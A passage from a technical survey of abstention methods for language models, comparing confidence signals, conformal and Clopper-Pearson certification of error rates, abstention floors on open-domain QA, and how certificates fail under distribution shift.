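The researchers split the calibration set into five parts and scored each part with a predictor trained on the other four. This keeps each answer's score from depending on its own label, but the predictors still learn from labels that the calibration later reuses. The calibration scores also come from five different predictors, so they may not match the scores of new answers exactly. Training one predictor on a separate set of questions would avoid both problems.

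*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two scores on identical answers from Qwen3-14B. One is P(True). The other is a LoRA selector trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with exact match as the correctness rule. The researchers converted both scores to probabilities using 500 further questions, then released answers above a cutoff of 0.65 or 0.85. On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, coverage and selective risk were:

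| Cutoff | P(True) | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 40.2% / 23.0% | 41% / 16.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% / 0% | 20.9% / 11.3% |
| Both combined | 20.2% / 23.0% | 30.9% / 14.5% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because coverage is almost the same, and there the selector reduced the error rate by about 30%. The increase in average coverage comes almost entirely from the second row, where P(True) released only two answers because its converted scores rarely exceeded 0.85. A threshold chosen from labelled data might have been lower for P(True) and still kept the error rate acceptable, so the gain in coverage at a fixed error target could be smaller.

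The selector helped because it improved the ranking of answers, raising AUROC from 77.9% to 85.2%. In a control experiment, the researchers used the same 8,000 labels to refit the conversion of P(True) into a probability. This rescaling left the ranking the same, and coverage and risk hardly changed. The researchers also tried four ways of using reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself to abstain. All four did worse on average than the simple P(True) filter on a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones.

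The selector's ranking transferred to a new dataset better than its cutoffs did. On NQ-Open, its AUROC was 78.7%, compared with 64.8% for P(True), but 34% of the answers it scored above the 0.85 cutoff were marked wrong. Exact match exaggerates these error rates. Reviewers checked 62 responses from both datasets that exact match had marked wrong and found that 40 were right, although the sample was not random.

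### A guarantee on coverage instead of errors

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* takes its confidence signal from the model's layers. It measures how much the parts thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation, how far they rotate it, and how closely the resulting representation resembles those of earlier right and wrong answers. A trained classifier combines these measurements with token probabilities.

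This method guarantees coverage, unlike the other certified methods. The developer chooses a coverage level $1-\alpha$, so α here is the share of questions to decline. The threshold is the uncertainty score at the corresponding rank among $n$ calibration questions. If no scores tie, the system answers a new question with probability between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The guarantee holds for any score and needs no correctness labels, but it doesn't limit the error rate.

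The paper also states a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers given:

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of right answers in the calibration set, and $1-\beta$ is roughly the share of them that pass the threshold. In the running example, 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and the system gives 600 answers, 540 of them right. The formula gives 89.8%, just below the measured 90%. The proof treats the measured accuracy $c/n$ as the model's true accuracy, so the result is an estimate with no margin for an unlucky sample. Because the threshold doesn't depend on the labels, the Clopper-Pearson bound would guarantee the 12.2% limit on selective risk calculated earlier.

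With Gemma 3 4B, the score had the highest AUROC of nine signals on each of six datasets, ranging from 71% to 86%. On CommonsenseQA, however, it beat plain perplexity by only one percentage point, 72% to 71%. Building the score required correctness labels for 80% of the questions, while most of the competing signals needed no labels.

### Supplied texts and questions from memory

The best signal can depend on where the model gets its answer. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, tested a signal based on *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. They randomly switched off about 15% of the heads in one layer, repeated this 40 times, and measured how much the predictions for the same answer changed. They expected the signal to work when the model takes its answer from a supplied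 passage, since the heads carry that information, and less well when it recalls a fact.

In one test, they took the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest sequence probability, then declined half of those according to either the new signal or entropy. The share of wrong answers was:

| Dataset | Source of the answer | Before | After masking heads | After using entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
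| BabiQA | Supplied text | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | Supplied text | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | Memory | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

The masking signal was better with supplied texts, and entropy was slightly better when the model answered from memory. A further test used the same questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with and without the passage. The masking signal was about as good as sequence probability with the passage and significantly worse than sequence probability without it, so the change in ranking isn't just a difference between datasets. Even with the passage, though, at least one other signal beat masking on three of the four models.

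Kim and colleagues also added the masking signal to a logistic regression fitted to all answers, and the overall risk-coverage curve did not change. The signal's extra information was concentrated among the confident answers, so a single fit to all answers hid it. A developer with a strict target should therefore train and compare signals on the answers most likely to pass the threshold.

### Costs and choice

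Apart from the calibration labels that every signal needs, the costs differ:

| Signal | Extra work per question | Access to the model | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities | None |
| Self-evaluation | One short call | Token probabilities, or text only for a stated percentage | None |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | 10–20 more answers, then comparisons | Text only | None |
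| Correctness probe | Very little | Hidden states | 700 in Phillips and colleagues' tests |
| LoRA predictor | One call to the predictor | Weights of the model that becomes the predictor | 8,000 for the trained selector |
| Masking heads | 40 partial runs | Weights | None |

A developer can compute semantic entropy from text alone by counting the samples in each group. Another version weights the groups by token probability. Phillips and colleagues need only a single run of the model to combine the correctness probe with token probability or the entropy probe. Their combination with semantic entropy still needs ten samples, although they write that combining signals requires no more than a single run.

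Kim and colleagues measured answering times on one graphics processor. A typical CoQA question took 4.1 seconds with sequence probability as the score, 6.4 seconds with masking heads and 8.7 seconds with semantic entropy. For the shorter texts in SQuAD, the times were 0.8, 2.5 and 2.2 seconds, respectively. If the system already draws samples, for instance to build an answer set, an agreement score adds only the computation needed to compare them.

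For trained predictors, labels are likely to cost more than computing. Training the selector three times took less than two hours in total on one machine. Exact match can label thousands of answers automatically where reference answers exist, but if experts have to judge each answer, every label used for training is one fewer for certification. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide hidden states, but a developer can still train a predictor from an open model that takes the closed model's questions and answers as input.

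A sensible first step is to use a development set to measure the error rate among answers on which all samples agree. If that error rate is above the target, an agreement score alone will not be enough, and the developer should try a probe, a trained predictor or outside evidence. The developer can then compare the candidates' coverage at the target on the same set, choose one, and certify its threshold on fresh labels.

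## Coverage on open-domain question answering

A model that answers from memory lacks some of the facts it needs, so a certified system has to decline most questions that depend on those missing facts. Kotte calculates the smallest share of questions a system must decline in order to meet a given target.

### The abstention floor

Let $\mu$ be the share of questions that the model would get wrong if it answered everything, and let $c$ be the coverage. If selective risk is at most $\alpha$, at least a share $(1-\alpha)c$ of all questions receive a right answer. The model only has right answers for a share $1-\mu$. Therefore

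$$(1-\alpha)c\le 1-\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-c\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

This is the *abstention floor*. It applies even to a selector that knows which answers are wrong.

If the model is wrong on 40% of questions and the target error rate is 5%, the selector must leave at least 0.35/0.95, or about 37%, of questions unanswered. Out of 1,000 questions, a perfect selector could release all 600 right answers and at most 31 wrong ones while keeping the error rate among released answers within 5%, which leaves 369 questions unanswered.

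For a limit on the joint error rate, the floor is slightly lower, at $\mu-\alpha$, or 35% in this example. The floor for the error rate among answered questions is higher if answers can be partly wrong, because declining a question then removes less error. Kotte's formula replaces the 1 in the denominator with the largest possible loss for a single answer. If that loss is 0.8, the floor in the example rises to 47%.

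Real systems decline more than the floor, because their scores rank some wrong answers above right ones and their calibration sets are finite. Suppose a score ranks the answers in the example like this:

| Position in the ranking | Wrong in this band | Selective risk when accepting everything down to here |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 2% | 2% |
| 30–50% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 50–100% | 75% | 40% |

A developer who knew these error rates could answer 50% of questions, compared with 63% for a perfect ranking. Estimating them requires a safety margin. With 1,000 calibration questions, the top half contains about 25 errors in 500 answers, but the Clopper-Pearson test with δ = 5% allows only 16, so the developer can expect to certify only about 34% coverage. With 10,000 calibration questions, this rises to about 45%.

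The margin lowers coverage substantially here because the risk changes slowly between 30% and 50% coverage. With a perfect ranking, the same test on 1,000 questions would lower coverage by only about one percentage point.

### Floors for open models

Kotte used exact match to measure how often four Qwen2.5 models were wrong on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents. The floors are for a 10% target.

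| Model | TriviaQA error rate | Floor | NQ-Open error rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55% | 50% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 39% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34% | 27% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27% | 19% | 70% | 67% |

None of these combinations yielded a certificate at the 10% target, and on NQ-Open none did even at 20%. Kotte attributes this to the floor, but the floor alone would let the largest model answer 81% of TriviaQA questions.

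Part of the difference comes from how well the scores rank answers. Kotte tested the 72B model only with scores based on token probabilities. Averaged across the models, these scores ranked a right TriviaQA answer above a wrong one in 60–62% of pairs, compared with 82% for agreement among samples.

The tests also make certification harder than necessary. Kotte uses fixed-sequence testing and starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration answers. At a 10% target with δ = 10%, the three tests in the paper need 150, 71 and 49 error-free answers to certify a threshold, while Clopper-Pearson needs 22. If the first threshold accepts only slightly more than 20 answers, all three tests fail there and the search ends. The first threshold can accept more answers when scores have many ties, as with agreement among ten samples. The lack of certificates therefore doesn't show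 that a 10% target can't be met. In the SC-LEC experiments described earlier, 3–29% of TriviaQA questions were answered at that target using union-bound tests.

### CIC

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, report much higher coverage on trivia. Their method, CIC, starts from $K$ thresholds on an uncertainty score, which the developer fixes before seeing the calibration labels. For each threshold $t$, it computes an upper bound $B(t;\delta/K)$ on selective risk, using either Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding. It then picks

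$$\hat t=\max\{t:\ B(t;\delta/K)\le\alpha\}.$$

This is the union-bound method described earlier, and the proof holds for independent calibration questions.

The algorithm that Dong and Shinnou publish and use tries every uncertainty value in the calibration set as a threshold, tests each at the full δ, and keeps the largest that passes, even if stricter thresholds failed. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but without a stop at the first failure it amounts to the second rule in COIN, so their theorem doesn't cover their experiments.

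Using a union bound to correct for testing 100 thresholds would reduce coverage somewhat. With 2,000 accepted answers, a 5% target error rate and δ = 5%, a single Clopper-Pearson test allows about 83 errors, while the union bound allows about 68.

The experiments used semantic entropy from ten samples and seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all now old. A trivia answer counted as correct if a sentence-similarity model scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. The researchers randomly split the questions in half 100 times. The table shows coverage and selective risk with the Clopper-Pearson bound for five of the models. The third column gives the highest coverage that the floor allows at a 5% target.

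| Dataset and model | Error rate without abstention | Highest possible coverage at 5% | Result at 5% | Result at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 88% | 23.8% / 3.8% | 51.7% / 8.6% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 92% | 39.0% / 3.7% | 83.3% / 9.1% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 96% | 62.1% / 4.0% | 99.9% / 8.8% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 93% | 71.6% / 4.2% | 93.7% / 9.0% |
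| TriviaQA, Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 93% | 56.7% / 3.7% | 89.1% / 9.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 80% | 17.6% / 4.0% | 62.3% / 9.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 83% | 57.2% / 4.3% | 76.6% / 9.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 88% | 66.1% / 4.4% | 86.5% / 9.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 77% | 39.1% / 4.1% | 60.8% / 9.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 69% | 4.1% / 5.5% | 13.2% / 7.1% |

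At the 5% target, coverage depends heavily on the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B and Vicuna-13B have almost the same error rate on TriviaQA, but Llama answers 72% of questions and Vicuna 57%. Llama also answers more than Qwen2.5-14B, which makes fewer errors overall.

The averages leave out splits in which no threshold passed. At the 5% target, this happened in 34 of 100 splits for Qwen2.5-3B on both datasets. Counting those splits as zero lowers the model's average coverage on TriviaQA from 24% to 16%.

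For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a threshold passed at the 5% target in only 14 splits. In those splits, an average of 5.5% of the answers given were wrong. The excess over the target is within the noise expected from so few answers.

The correctness rule matters even more than the search. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.8% of trivia questions by Dong and Shinnou's rule and on 34% by Kotte's exact match. In the COIN experiments, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its similarity score was above 0.7, and about 19% of the same model's answers were wrong at a loose target. Different prompts and question samples may explain part of the spread. To meet a 10% error target, the model would have to abstain on at least 27% of questions by Kotte's figure, but on none by Dong and Shinnou's. Exact match rejects many right answers, and a similarity cutoff of 0.6 may accept many wrong ones.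 Without human labels, we can't tell how far the 62% coverage at the 5% target reflects the model's actual accuracy.

### Floors for current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that aren't fully correct.

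Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $r$ is its share of right answers, then $r-0.11(1-r)=0.54$, which gives $r$ = 59%. Apart from Fable's accuracy, the figures in this table are calculations from the published scores:

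| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Selective risk, leaving out partly right answers | 24% | 7% |
| Floor at a 5% target | 28% | 38% |
| Highest possible coverage at a 5% target | 72% | 62% |

Fable answers more questions correctly, so its highest possible coverage is ten percentage points above Gemini's. To reach it, a selector would have to remove about five in six of Fable's wrong answers while keeping every correct one. Gemini already declines most of the questions it would get wrong, so a selector would have to remove only about a third of its remaining errors to meet the 5% target. Gemini may well answer more questions in practice as a result.

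These floors are probably too high for everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. They also count every declined question as one the model couldn't answer. Fable would get some of those right by guessing, which would lower its floor slightly.

The figures are measurements without a guarantee, but an operator could certify such a model using the operator's own questions. Suppose 7.2% of Gemini's answers to those questions were also wrong, and the operator wanted a 10% limit with δ = 5%. A Clopper-Pearson test would pass about half the time with 310 labelled answers and more than nine times in ten with 1,000.

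The operator would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model, and new versions come out often. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. Such an update raises the highest possible coverage but leaves more errors for the selector to catch.

### The results side by side

The table gives one result for each method that answers or declines single questions. The union-bound tests from the SC-LEC experiments have a separate row.

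| Method | Model and dataset | Correctness rule | Guarantee | Target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention | Gemini Pro, TriviaQA | Word overlap | Joint error rate, average | 10% | 35% |
| Conformal Alignment | LLaMA-2-13B-chat, TriviaQA | Word overlap | Batch false discovery rate, average | 5% | About 40% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Natural Questions | Human labels | Selective risk, gap in the proof | 25% | 73% |
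| COIN | Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | Chosen option | Selective risk, high-probability if the search stops at the first failure | 15% | At least 83% |
| LEC | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Automatic match | Selective risk, proof fails | 5% | 2.6% |
| SC-LEC | Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | Automatic match | Selective risk, averaged over part of the calibration data | 20% | 39% |
| Union-bound tests | Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | Automatic match | Selective risk, high-probability | 20% | 58% |
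| Lin and Dong | Two models, MedMCQA | Chosen option | Selective risk, only in the limit | 10% | 35% |
| Kotte | Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | Exact match | Selective risk, high-probability | 10% | None certified |
| CIC | Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | Sentence similarity | None for the search used | 10% | 99.9% |
| Trained selector | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Exact match | None | None (11% measured) | 21% |

Only SC-LEC and the union-bound tests used the same answers, labels and target, so only their results can be compared directly. Kotte and CIC used the same model, dataset and target, but one certified nothing and the other answered almost everything, mostly because they used different rules for judging whether an answer was correct.

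The methods in the first two rows limit different error rates from those in the other rows. The COIN and MedMCQA results come from multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess from a short list, so they give little information about open questions. Lin and Dong's coverage on MedMCQA falls from 35% to 10% when the target error rate drops from 10% to 5%. At the 5% target, no threshold was feasible in 22% of runs.

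No row in the table combines a current model, human labels and a valid guarantee at a 5% error target. The most useful certified result for open-domain questions is the 58% coverage of the union-bound tests, but their target is loose, allowing one answer in five to be wrong.

### When the questions change

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested what happens when the questions come from a new source. The researchers kept the TriviaQA conversion and cutoffs described earlier and applied them to 500 questions from NQ-Open. Coverage and selective risk by exact match were:

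| Score and cutoff | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), 0.65 | 40.2% / 23.0% | 21.2% / 63.2% |
| Trained selector, 0.65 | 41% / 16.2% | 14.7% / 45.7% |
| Trained selector, 0.85 | 20.9% / 11.3% | 4.3% / 33.8% |

With both scores, the system declined more of the unfamiliar questions, but far too few to keep the error rate down. At the 0.85 cutoff, the selector's error rate tripled even though coverage fell by four fifths. Even after the researchers corrected the labels that reviewers had checked, the selector did no better on their measure of right and wrong answers than a system that declines every question.

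A system that receives correct answers after deployment can adjust its threshold. Kotte tested one such method, *adaptive conformal inference*, on 16 transfers between datasets. Selective risk exceeded the 10% target in 14 of them. In the transfer from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, Qwen2.5-14B answered 92% of questions and got 73% of those wrong.

Kotte concludes that adaptation can't overcome the floor, but the test was flawed because the update, as printed, lowers the confidence threshold after an error, so the system answers more questions when it should answer fewer. A corrected update would bring the joint error rate close to the target over time, but not the selective risk.

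Kotte also proves that a system can't guarantee its selective risk under arbitrary change if it only receives labels for the questions it answered. The change may begin at the first question it answers, making its error rate at that point 100%. Kotte argues that labels for every question remove this obstacle, and a monitor with such labels stayed within the target in all 16 transfers. But this monitor also has to decide whether to answer before it sees the label, so the same argument applies to it, and a guarantee still requires some assumption about how the questions change.

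A certificate can also fail when the mix of familiar topics changes, even if the assistant's accuracy on each topic stays the same. Suppose a company certifies its assistant at a selective risk of at most 5%. Of every 1,000 answers, 950 are about products, with 33 wrong, and 50 are about tax, with 15 wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8%, but the rate for tax is 30%. If tax questions rise to a quarter of all answers before a filing deadline, the overall error rate reaches about 10%.

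Breaking the calibration results down by topic would reveal the problem. With 15 errors in 50 tax answers, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate for tax is above 19%. To certify a 5% error rate for tax alone, it would need at least 59 tax answers without an error, or about 1,180 calibration answers at the original mix. Until it has a model that could pass this test, the company can decline all tax questions, which removes 5% of its answers and lowers the average error rate to 3.5%.
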